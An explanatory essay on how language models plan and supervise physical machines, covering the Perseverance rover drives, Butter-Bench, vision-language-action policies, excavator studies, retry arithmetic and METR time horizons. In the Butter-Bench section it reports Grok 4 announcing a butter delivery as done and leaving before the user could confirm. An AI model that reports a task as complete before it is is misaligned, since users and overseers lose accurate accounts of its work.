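Claude could program the robot dog in Project Fetch without knowing how to keep it upright, because a low-level controller moved the legs. Rovers, household robots and excavators also need low-level controllers. A language model's contribution to each depends on who sets the goal, who plans the steps, what corrects the movements and who can stop the machine.

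### Twenty corrections a second

A control loop measures what a machine is doing, compares this with a target and corrects the difference, usually many times a second. *From Target Selection to Digging* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small hydraulic excavator whose fastest cylinder moves at up to 44 millimetres a second. A trained policy chooses new target speeds 20 times a second. A separate microcontroller compares them with the measured speeds and adjusts the signals to the hydraulics.

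Suppose a cylinder has to move 20 millimetres, and a simple controller sets its speed in proportion to the distance left:

speed (mm/s) = 2 × distance left (mm)

The cylinder starts 20 millimetres from its target, and the controller first sets its speed to 40 millimetres a second. The controller corrects the speed 20 times a second, so the cylinder moves 2 millimetres before the next measurement. With 18 millimetres left, the controller slows it to 36 millimetres a second. The cylinder covers a tenth of the remaining distance between corrections, and after one second it has about 2.4 millimetres left.

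Now suppose a language model applies the same rule but needs ten seconds for each correction. The cylinder keeps moving at 40 millimetres a second for all ten seconds and ends up 380 millimetres past the target, unless it reaches the end of its travel first. In general, if T is the number of seconds between corrections, each one multiplies the distance left by

1 − 2T,

which is 0.9 for a twentieth of a second and −19 for ten seconds. A gentler rule would avoid the overshoot, but the cylinder would then take ten seconds to move 2 centimetres, and the model couldn't react if the bucket hit a rock in the meantime.

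A ten-second delay is realistic, since the Gemini agents in Minecraft made a model call about every 16 seconds. A model can work around the delay by ordering one short movement, letting the machine stop and then checking the result, much as Astra played Portal. This works for a slow robot on a flat floor, but it works badly for an excavator bucket halfway through a dig, because the right movement depends on how hard the soil pushes back.

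### Two drives on Mars

A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so operators can't steer a rover live. Instead, they plan a route, send it and see the result later. They normally place waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart, and the rover takes up a new set of instructions at each one.

NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes that engineers had planned with Claude. The second drive took two and a half hours, or about 1.6 metres a minute. At that speed, the rover would cover about 66 metres between sending a picture to Earth and receiving a correction.

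Engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that led the test, first supplied Claude Code with data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then used high-resolution orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its own waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for an earlier rover mission.

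The engineers ran these commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. They also reviewed the route themselves and split it into shorter segments in a narrow corridor, because ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples beside it more clearly. Anthropic calls the changes minor. NASA JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", which is true only of the first draft.

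Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. The correction was therefore worth making, though we can't tell from it whether Claude's version would have failed.

Claude had no part in controlling the rover during the drives. Perseverance's own navigation system, AutoNav, helped it steer around obstacles between waypoints. People could reject the plan before sending it, but a command to stop would have arrived 20 minutes late, so only the onboard software could react in time.

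The drives are good evidence that a language model can produce a usable plan for an expensive machine from real terrain data. They provide almost no evidence about whether it can recover from problems, because Claude never had to respond to something going wrong on Mars. The engineers estimate that this method will halve their route-planning time, but two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude's routes would need more serious correction.

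### Passing the butter

Household robots can contact a model during a task, so researchers can use them to test whether the model detects problems as they arise. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models direct a small wheeled robot around an office to deliver butter to someone who had asked for it.

Andon Labs chose a robot with no arms so that the test would measure the model's decisions and not its skill at gripping things. The model could command the robot to drive a given distance, turn by a given angle, take a photo, return to its charger or go to a point on a map. It could also exchange messages with people. The robot's own software tracked the robot's position on the map, planned the path and steered around obstacles.

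Each model attempted six tasks five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web interface with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The table shows how often the three best models and the people succeeded:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
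| Notice that the user has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of up to 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make a whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

With five attempts per task, a single attempt changes the score by 20 percentage points. The gap between the models and the people is much larger than that. Slow reactions can't explain it either, because the robot's software handled the movements and people had to use the same commands. *LLM robots can't pass butter*, Andon Labs' post about the test, makes the same point about the human comparison.

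Many of the failures occurred because the models did not check the situation. In the waiting task, Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have answered. No model noticed that the user had moved, although the robot had a camera and could send a message to ask.

Claude Opus 4.1 failed to identify the butter in a different way. It picked out the correct bag as a possibility and tried to get a closer look. It turned the robot 45 degrees to the right, judged that this was too far, turned it 90 degrees to the left twice and gave up, lost. The robot was then facing 135 degrees to the left of its starting direction. GPT-5 drove the robot 20 centimetres closer, took a photo and read a sticker about keeping the contents cold. Sharrock and colleagues say that seeking more information was sensible, even though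 Claude's attempt counted as a failure.

Claude's 60% in route planning overstates its skill. The models repeatedly picked points in a straight line to the kitchen, through the walls. According to Sharrock and colleagues, failed attempts sometimes made the robot drift around a corner until it was within 4 metres of the kitchen, so the success owed more to luck than skill.

The test also showed a problem that a better map would not have solved. One model tried to take the robot down a flight of stairs, and avoided stairs only after the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. In another case, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, but it steered too imprecisely and drove the robot over the edge, and nothing in the robot's software stopped it.

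Butter-Bench dates from October 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The later tests with robot dogs and drones didn't repeat its tasks, so they don't show whether newer models have learned to wait for an answer.

### Adding hands

A robot that picks things up needs far more corrections than one that only drives. Many current systems do this with a vision-language-action policy, a network trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model that already connects images and text, then train it on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks.

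Such a policy typically produces movements in short series called chunks. In *LA4VLA* (2026), which tested a robot arm on tasks such as putting a book on a shelf, 800 small control steps corresponded to about 32 chunks of 25 steps. The policy therefore runs once per chunk, and the arm's own controllers can follow each step.

Sharrock and colleagues explain that Figure and Google DeepMind build robots in which a language model plans what to do and a separate vision-language-action policy controls movement. Figure uses a fairly small language model, which answers faster. Malde's Minecraft agent similarly divided planning and movement between Astra and Jev.

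The reasoning model needs information about which actions are currently possible. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) describes an early solution called SayCan, which multiplies two scores for each available skill. A language model estimates how well the skill fits the task, and another network estimates whether the robot can carry it out now. Suppose a user asks the robot to wipe a table and the sponge is out of view. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for fit but only 0.1 for feasibility, which gives 0.06. "Look for the sponge" might score 0.3 for fit and 0.9 for feasibility, which gives 0.27, so the robot would look first.

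In *LM-X* (2026), the policy itself predicts how far a task has progressed, which events are occurring and how uncertain it is. For three tasks, including inserting a part precisely and arranging tableware, the predicted events also influenced the robot's movements. For the other four, validation tests favoured controlling the movements without those predictions.

The trials covered seven tasks on four real robots, with 20 attempts at each task. *LM-X* succeeded in 73.5% of attempts on average. Two existing policies trained on the same demonstrations, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, averaged 50.7% and 36.4%. The new system's success rate varied widely by task, from 40% on one to 90% on others. The rates for individual tasks are also uncertain because 20 attempts is a small sample. If a robot succeeds in 16 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

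π0.5 did about as well in a separate study with other tasks. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) gave it 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks and 30 seconds per attempt. It succeeded in 42.5% of 80 attempts, and a version that had also learned to predict video succeeded in 61.25%. In both studies the researchers were comparing their own method with others, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the improvement.

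These are respectable rates for single tasks, but household jobs often consist of several in a row. If a job had ten tasks, and each succeeded 73.5% of the time regardless of the others, the whole job would succeed in

0.735¹⁰ ≈ 4.6%

of attempts. If a reasoning model noticed every failure and had the policy try once more, each task would succeed about 93% of the time and the whole job about 48% of the time. Noticing failures could therefore be worth more than a moderate improvement in the movements. However, this calculation assumes that the robot can try again, which it can't if it has dropped a glass. The Butter-Bench models were also poor at exactly this kind of checking.

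Robots are much more reliable when people design the surroundings for them. Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* and, based on interviews with roboticists, put the reliability of commercial warehouse picking above 99%. They found that few demonstrations tested whether a robot could handle new objects or places. They singled out construction sites as especially difficult because the surroundings keep changing.

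### Assistants in the cab and trucks without drivers

News about AI in heavy machinery often mixes products that answer questions with products that move the machine. In January 2026 Caterpillar demonstrated an AI assistant in a small excavator, the Cat 306 CR. According to NVIDIA, which supplied the computer and speech software, the small language model Qwen3 4B interpreted spoken requests on the excavator, without an internet connection.

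Caterpillar describes the assistant mainly as a coach for the operator. The company says it can change settings by voice command, help with troubleshooting and help direct the machine. The operator still decides where to dig and can set safety limits, such as E-Ceiling, which restricts how high the arm can go. Caterpillar (2026) announced the assistant alongside a preview of autonomous construction machines, so the excavator demonstration isn't evidence that a language model can dig.

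Autonomous haul trucks have a much longer record. The Daily Upside's *Caterpillar Gets Physical With Construction Site AI* repeats a claim Caterpillar had made three years earlier, that its autonomous machines had moved more than 11 billion metric tons of material and travelled more than 380 million kilometres. Caterpillar's digital chief, Ogi Redzic, told Observer in September 2026 that mines had used such machines for decades without safety incidents. These are the company's own claims, but they describe years of paid work rather than a demonstration.

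This record provides little evidence about language models, because the trucks were working long before such models existed. Driving is also the easier part of the job. Redzic considers construction sites more complex than mines and expects machines there to start with single assigned tasks, with people still involved. In May 2026, Zoomlion, a Chinese manufacturer with nearly 100 driverless mining trucks in operation, demonstrated digging and hauling together, but the excavator was remotely controlled, according to AAP's *Zoomlion Highlights Advanced, Green and Intelligent Mining Solutions*.

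In November 2026 Zoomlion showed an earthmoving machine that it says can work autonomously. Geekweek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę na placu budowy. Pokazali nową maszynę* (2026) reports that the machine's vision-language-action model identifies objects, works out their position and size, and chooses how to move them. The machine loaded material automatically in live demonstrations at a trade fair. Zoomlion says the machine can also build walls and align pipes, placing objects with centimetre accuracy.

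The report doesn't include the number of attempts or the success rate, and at a trade fair the company could choose the ground, the objects and the timing. The demonstration therefore shows that the machine can load material under those conditions, but not how often it would succeed on a building site.

### Excavators with measured results

Researchers have published better figures for smaller experiments. In *ExT*, Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues (2025) ran a trained policy on a full-size Menzi Muck M545 excavator. The policy has about 25 million parameters, far fewer than a language model, and doesn't process language.

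It learned almost entirely in simulation. One set of training examples contained 150,000 successful digs, equivalent to about 15 days of continuous digging. Other sets taught it to move the arm and unload the bucket. In 2,000 collisions with buried objects, a person took over the simulated machine and showed how to free the bucket.

On the real excavator, the policy completed six cycles of digging, unloading and moving back. Each took 36 seconds on average and moved 0.96 cubic metres of soil. The bucket reached the ground about 11 centimetres from its digging target and released the soil about 6.5 centimetres from its unloading target. People chose both targets, and simple fixed rules switched from one stage to the next.

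The excavator also hit a buried rock, detected the stall from its joints, opened the bucket and pulled back. In simulation, the policy recovered from such collisions 99.5% of the time. It reacted much faster than a language model could. But it had learned this particular response from examples, and the six cycles took less than four minutes in total.

Zhao and colleagues also automated the choice of where to dig. Their small excavator measures the pile with lidar and gives each possible digging spot a score:

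score = 0.35 × soil depth + 0.25 × confidence + 0.20 × clearance + 0.10 × relative height − 0.10 × roughness

Confidence is the quality of the measurement, and clearance is the distance from the pile's edge. Spots in the middle of the allowed height range score higher on relative height. A new spot replaces the current one only if its score is at least 0.10 higher and it keeps appearing in successive maps, so small measurement errors don't make the machine switch spots.

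One trained policy then moves the bucket to the pile, and another digs. The digging policy learned from 104 recordings of a person at the controls. It plans 20 commands ahead but carries out only ten before taking a new observation. It picked up 6.52 kilograms per cycle, compared with 2.68 for a fixed digging movement. In three further runs, the excavator took five scoops in a row without human help as the pile changed shape. However, the excavator stayed in one place throughout, and the tests used a single type of soil.

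*Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) used the same 12-ton excavator model as Zhai and colleagues, but a person had to mark the target rock in the camera image. *ExACT* (2024) and *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation* (2026) tested their policies only in simulators.

In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), the policy observes the site once before each dig and outputs four numbers that define the movement. Onboard controllers then guide the bucket. A language model is fast enough to make one such decision per dig.

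### GPT-5 plans one load of soil

Tsutsumi, Itsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees*, used GPT-5 to plan the work of a real ZX200 excavator and a dump truck. The model's instruction was to excavate soil once and take it to a dumping site.

People had defined a handful of skills for each machine, such as moving to a place or excavating and releasing soil. The model arranged these in order and added flags, which are shared true-or-false values that tell one machine what the other has done. A simplified plan might look like this:

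```text
1. excavator: move to starting pose
2. truck: drive to loading site      wait for: excavator_ready
3. excavator: dig and fill truck     wait for: truck_in_place
4. excavator: move to starting pose  wait for: truck_loaded
5. truck: drive to dumping site      wait for: truck_loaded and excavator_ready
6. truck: dump soil                  wait for: truck_at_dump
```

Mistakes are likely in the conditions. If step 5 waited only for "excavator_ready", the truck might drive away empty, because that flag could still be true from step 1. If it waited only for "truck_loaded", the truck could leave while the bucket was still above it.

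The model then turned the plan into a behaviour tree for each machine. A behaviour tree is a structure of checks and actions that software runs through repeatedly, interrupting an action if a condition stops being true. Standard robotics programs carried out the movements. On the test site, the two machines completed the job, taking turns without getting in each other's way.

Tsutsumi and colleagues ran many more trials in simulation, with 15 instructions for single machines and 15 that required an excavator and one or two trucks to cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each completed all 15 single-machine instructions and 14 of the 15 cooperative ones. An open model, gpt-oss:120b, completed only one of the cooperative instructions. Claude's one failure was on a job with two trucks and four loads, where its plan exceeded the output limit.

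However, a person could correct the model once at each of the two steps. Without these corrections, gpt-oss:120b's success rate on single-machine instructions fell from 93% to 40%. Tsutsumi and colleagues don't give uncorrected figures for the two stronger models, so it is unclear how much those models relied on the corrections.

Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 50 seconds to plan the cooperative jobs, and GPT-5.2 took 143 seconds. These delays didn't matter because the model finished planning before the machines moved. For the same reason, the trial on real machines couldn't show whether GPT-5 would cope with an unexpected failure, such as a truck getting stuck in mud.

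The table shows how the work was divided in these cases. People on site could presumably stop any of the machines as well.

| Machine | Who set the goal | What planned the work | What corrected the movements | What could interrupt them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 306 CR with assistant | Operator | Operator, with advice | Operator and the machine's controls | Operator; limits such as E-Ceiling |
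| Driverless haul trucks | Mine staff | Navigation software | Onboard controllers | Obstacle avoidance |
| Zoomlion's earthmoving machine | Zoomlion's staff, in the demonstration | Vision-language-action model, according to the company | The same model, with live feedback | Electronic safety zones |
| Menzi Muck M545 in *ExT* | Researchers | Fixed rules | Trained policy and speed controllers | Policy, when the bucket stalled |
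| Small excavator of Zhao and colleagues | Researchers | Scoring formula and fixed stages | Trained policies and a microcontroller | Software that monitored the commands |
| ZX200 and dump truck | Person who wrote the instruction | GPT-5, using ready-made skills | Standard motion software | Conditions in the behaviour tree |

A general-purpose language model planned the work of a full-size excavator only in the last case, and the published trial on real machines covers a single load of soil. There appears to be no public test in which such a model operated an excavator or similar machine without skills that people had prepared for it.

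## How game play compares with operating machines

GPT-5 planned the excavator job in advance and left the movements to other software. Similarly, the Gemini agents in Minecraft wrote programs that Mineflayer carried out. But failures are easier to undo in Minecraft, where a player who dies reappears at its bed, than with real machines, where a falling load can crush a truck. The table compares five cases on this and other points.

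| | Gemini team in Minecraft | Claude in Pokémon Red | Claude Opus 4.7 with the robot dog | Claude and the Mars rover | GPT-5 with an excavator and truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can observe | Exact game data as text, including hidden blocks | Screenshots with walkable tiles marked | Camera and lidar data | Orbital images and slope data, before the drive | The instruction and the available skills, before the job |
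| Who handles fast control | Mineflayer and programs the agents wrote | Nobody, since the game waits | Built-in controller for walking, the model's program for the ball | The rover's own software | Standard motion software |
| Prior knowledge | Extensive, from training | Extensive, from training | Public information about the robot | Data and lessons from engineers | Skills that people defined |
| Cost of failure | Lost items and time | Lost time and game money | Possible injury or damage | Possible loss of the rover | Possible injury or damage |
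| Restarts | Free respawns | Return to a healing centre | Easy after a software error, not after a bad crash | None if the rover gets stuck for good | Only after a harmless error |
| How people know it worked | Server log | Public stream | Anthropic's own judgement | NASA's report of the drive | Researchers' report of the trial |

Games and machines differ less in their need for fast control than one might expect. A language model is too slow to fight a zombie in Minecraft or keep a robot dog upright, but other software can do both. Where such software exists, the model's slowness is not a good reason to dismiss the Minecraft result.

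Skill at planning helps very little without a system that can reliably carry out the movements. When Anthropic had models control a robot arm directly, the newer ones got better at reaching and grasping objects but completed the full task at most 5.5% of the time. They did far better when a pretrained vision-language-action policy made the movements and the language model supervised it. Newer models were also better at recognising when a movement proposed by the policy would fail. The Gemini agents' work was more like this supervising than like moving the arm directly.

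The difference in observations matters more. When a Minecraft program counts the pearls in a chest, the count is right, whereas a machine's software has to infer what happened from its sensors. In the excavator plan, the truck waited for a flag meaning that its load was in place. If the software sets that flag when the digging movement ends, without weighing the load, the truck will drive away even if the bucket came up empty, and the model will have no error message to act on. The Gemini run is therefore weaker evidence about noticing failures in a machine than about planning its work.

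### What a retry is worth

Suppose a job has 13 stages, the number of steps into which Faldor and colleagues divide the route to the dragon. Each attempt at a stage succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the agent gets only one attempt per stage, its chance of finishing the job is

0.9¹³ ≈ 25%.

If it gets three attempts, it fails a stage only when all three go wrong, which happens once in a thousand times. The chance of finishing is then

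(1 − 0.1³)¹³ = 0.999¹³ ≈ 99%.

Now suppose the agent can try as often as it likes, but one failure in ten ends the whole job. Let q be the chance that it eventually gets through a stage. The agent either succeeds at once or fails harmlessly and is back where it started, so

q = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × q.

This gives q = 0.9 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.989, and the chance of finishing all 13 stages is q¹³ ≈ 87%. If half of all failures end the job, the chance falls to about 50%.

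The agent is equally skilled in all these examples. Without retries, it would have to fail one attempt in a hundred, instead of one in ten, to finish 88% of jobs. Unlimited retries therefore help about as much here as a tenfold cut in errors, even though a tenth of the failures end the job.

Retries help much less when the same mistake causes every failure. Claude Opus 4.5 spent four days circling a Pokémon gym because it kept misjudging the same tree. In the extreme case, an agent always fails a tenth of the stages it might meet and always passes the rest. Its chance of finishing is then 25% again, no matter how often it retries.

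In the Gemini run, one of the four players died about every 2.7 minutes, and play went on. We can ask how harmless those deaths had to be. If each death had a chance f of ending the job, the chance of getting through all 605 would be

(1 − f)⁶⁰⁵.

With f at 1%, this is about 0.2%. The team would have an even chance only if no more than about one death in 870 ended the job. This calculation is somewhat unfair to the agents, because it keeps the number of deaths fixed. Some of the deaths were deliberate, and agents with more to lose might have played more carefully, though the run doesn't show whether they could have.

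Many failures with a machine are also harmless. A program that can't connect to a camera can try again, and so can an excavator that comes up with an empty bucket. Other failures can injure someone or break the machine, and a low overall error rate is not very reassuring if the agent can't tell in advance which actions carry that risk. A person can't stop a 12-ton excavator by grabbing it, as an organiser could with the runaway robot dog in Project Fetch.

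METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check are worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%. To reach 98% on a 13-stage job without retries, an agent would have to succeed at each stage about 99.8% of the time.

Engineers can get some of the benefit of retries by letting the agent fail in a simulation first. The JPL engineers did this with the rover's digital twin, where a bad route wastes only computing time. How much this helps depends on the simulation, which can't reveal a danger that its makers left out.

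### Why a 27-hour run is not a 27-hour time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It reflects the task's difficulty rather than the agent's working time, so an agent that took 27 hours to do what a skilled person does in one hour would have completed a one-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

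To measure a horizon, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as possible, with generally the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

An agent then attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time. METR fits a curve to the results, which in a simplified form is

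P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ).

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. It completes half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The Gemini run isn't enough to estimate h with this method. The curve fits a single success better as h increases, so one success sets no upper limit on h. METR needs both successes and failures on tasks of many lengths, and its estimates are rough even with about a thousand runs per model. In January 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes.

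The human figure isn't comparable with METR's either, because the 45-hour median includes time people spent playing for fun, whereas METR's professionals are trying to finish quickly. The human record in a random world is about 400 times shorter than that median. An experienced player heading straight for the dragon would probably need a few hours, but the Gemini study didn't measure this.

It is also unclear which people would make a fair comparison. METR's professionals know their field but are new to the project, so the closest equivalent might be a skilled video game player who has never seen Minecraft. Unlike that player, Gemini 4 Argon already had a lot of information about the game.

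Having four players also makes the run harder to compare with METR's tasks. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The route to the dragon has a fixed order, but parts of it can be done at the same time, as when three Gemini agents collected pearls while the fourth looked for blazes. Dividing or multiplying the 27 hours by four therefore doesn't give the time one skilled person would need.

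A 45-hour task would also have been too long for METR's earlier measurements. In March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks in its suite, none longer than 30 hours. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is close to 45 hours, but only by coincidence, since METR's tasks are mostly technical computer work.

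A model's time horizon can differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Newer models have improved a lot at both, so the gap may have changed. But a model with a long horizon for software may still have a short one for tasks that depend on sight.

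The physical world can shorten it further. METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. This estimate goes back to one informal trial, described in *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*. There were three serious mistakes in a job that would take an experienced person about seven minutes, or one every 2.3 minutes. If such mistakes occur at random, the chance of avoiding them for t minutes is

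e^(−t ÷ 2.3),

which falls to 50% after about 1.6 minutes. The chance of getting through the whole job without one is only about 5%. With so little data, the 95% interval for the horizon runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes.

The coffee estimate treats any serious mistake as a failure of the whole task. Under Minecraft's rules, the same agent could have kept making coffee until it got a good cup. The two results therefore differ partly because of what counted as failure, not only because of how hard it is to work in a kitchen.

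### From Minecraft to software and office work

Faldor and colleagues argue that agents will need the same skills they use in Minecraft to work dependably with people, because they will have to work as a team, recover from failures and pursue one goal for over a day. Their strongest support is that they used a general-purpose coding agent, so the argument doesn't assume that a specialised Minecraft agent could learn other kinds of work.

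METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system where every fix reveals new problems. The dragon fight was much like this, since the agents had to stop dying on arrival before they could find out why the dragon kept recovering. They also coordinated through 229 messages, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and don't require a team.

A sceptic can accept all of this but draw a narrower conclusion. Julian Togelius, who studies game-playing AI at New York University, has written a paper with colleagues that treats programming as a kind of game. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, they argue that programming has clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from tests, and that models do well at it because they have had so much training on it. Mineflayer turned Minecraft into a programming task. On this view,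 the model transferred its existing programming skill to the game, and the run shows how far that skill can carry it, rather than a transfer of skill from games to software.

This doesn't weaken the case for software much, because a company that wants software cares about exactly that skill. It weakens the case for office work in general more, because people often disagree about what a good result is. The dragon's death was easy to verify, and the agents could watch its health fall. No customer changed the requirements halfway through, and no manager wanted something slightly different from what the instructions asked for.

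In METR's follow-up to its original study, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. The November update included tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

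In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes the objection further. He uses data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than in benchmarks. He also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters' extrapolations implied. If he is right, even a properly measured time horizon for Minecraft would overstate what the same model could do at work. However, usage data also depend on what employees delegate. If they hand over harder or messier work as the models improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the models' abilities.

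Agents can retry more easily in software work than in most other jobs, because programmers can usually undo a change and run the tests again. A failed attempt then does little harm, as in Minecraft. But when an agent deletes a customer's records or emails the wrong person, the harm may be hard to undo. An employer could reasonably trust the same agent with a test version of a program but not with the live one.

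Little direct evidence shows that training on games makes a model better at software or office work, and some suggests it can make a model worse. Gameplay training lowered SIMA 2's coding score by 8%. In *lmgame-Bench*, training on a single game improved a model's results on planning tasks outside games, but those tasks were small puzzles. No published study appears to have trained a model on long games and then tested it on office or software tasks that take hours.

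### From games to robots

When Google DeepMind announced *SIMA 2*, it described the agent as a strong path towards applications in robotics. It argued that navigation, tool use and working with others are building blocks for future assistants in the physical world. SIMA 2 plays from the screen in real time, so the objection about hidden game data doesn't apply to it.

The SIMA team's best evidence is that SIMA 2 coped with places it had never encountered. Besides two games kept out of its training, the team tested it in worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive 3D scenes from a picture or a description. SIMA 2 could orient itself there, follow instructions and take sensible steps towards a goal. The team also reports that the agent could apply what it had learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another.

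None of these tests involved a robot, and SIMA 2's short memory would be a serious weakness in one. The agent's memory is short because a longer record would slow its responses. A household robot has to react quickly when somebody steps in front of it, but it also has to remember where it put the keys an hour ago. SIMA 2 doesn't yet show how to do both.

In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Togelius is interested in SIMA 2 but cautious. He calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode" and notes that earlier attempts to train one system on many games did not succeed. He is open-minded about SIMA 2's use for robots but says that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

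Playing a game is easier than operating a machine in some ways and harder in others. A game character opens a door at the press of a key, while a robot has to find the handle, grip it and pull without losing its balance. But each game has its own rules, whereas physical laws are the same everywhere. People can also give a robot extra sensors or rearrange its surroundings, as they do in warehouses. An agent that finishes a video game might therefore be useless in a kitchen, and a robot might be very good at its job even if it fails at the game.

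Driverless mining trucks were hauling ore long before any language model finished a game, and they work because people have limited what can happen around them. This is slightly at odds with the paper by Togelius and colleagues. According to NYU Tandon's summary, an AI that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. That may be true of a general-purpose robot.

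The paper also argues that language models' successes in games often depend on elaborate software built for one game, and that their performance drops sharply without it. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* reports that when Togelius updated an older benchmark to test language models on many games, he concluded, "They absolutely suck". The Pokémon runs of 2025 fit the paper's point about software well. But GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, so Togelius's verdict no longer holds for all new games.

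The paper proposes a stricter test, in which an AI would learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. This part of the challenge is still unmet, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are much too short to test this and none of the long games that models have finished was new to them.

In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured directly whether game data helps robots. They further trained an existing robot policy on 223 hours of people playing 20 games. The policy learned to predict the players' key presses and mouse movements, and what the screen would look like about a second later. They then trained this version and the original on the same robot tasks and tested both on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

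The original policy succeeded in 1,718 of 2,000 attempts (85.9%), and the version with game training succeeded in 1,811 (90.55%). This gain of 4.65 percentage points cut failures by about a third. It is too large to be luck, but the version with game training also had more training overall. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the game data. To do that, they could give the original policy the same amount of extra training on video unrelated to games.

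*D2E* (2025) found a gain of similar size after training on recordings of desktop computer use, including games. In one set of robot manipulation tests, the average success rate rose by roughly 5 percentage points, a relative increase of about a quarter over the baseline. The paper suggests that games teach a network to connect what it sees with a sequence of actions towards a goal. But it concludes from another result that precise human supervision matters more for manipulation than large amounts of varied data.

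The clearest test on a real robot comes from *From Gameplay to Policy* (2026), in which people played specially designed games with their bare hands. A model learned from their play where to touch an object and what state to bring it to. Its predictions then guided a separate policy that controlled a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a gripper, in three basic actions.

The robot succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts without this guidance and in 41 with it. With the same kind of guidance but no game training, it succeeded in only 28, so the improvement came from the games and not just from a larger system. With only 60 attempts in each condition, the size of the improvement is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 1 to 36 percentage points.

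These games were also much closer to the robot's work than Minecraft is. Players moved their own hands, and the researchers designed the games to record contact with objects. The result is good evidence that people can produce useful robot data by playing, but it provides little evidence about ordinary video games.

All three studies trained policies to control movement and tested them on short tasks. The Gemini agents learned nothing about movement from Minecraft, because Mineflayer handled it. A 5-point gain at moving objects therefore can't show whether an agent that organised a 27-hour dragon hunt could organise a day's work for a robot. To test this, researchers could take models that did well in long games and models that did badly, and give them all the same long job with a physical machine, using a capable low-level controller and a limited number of retries.
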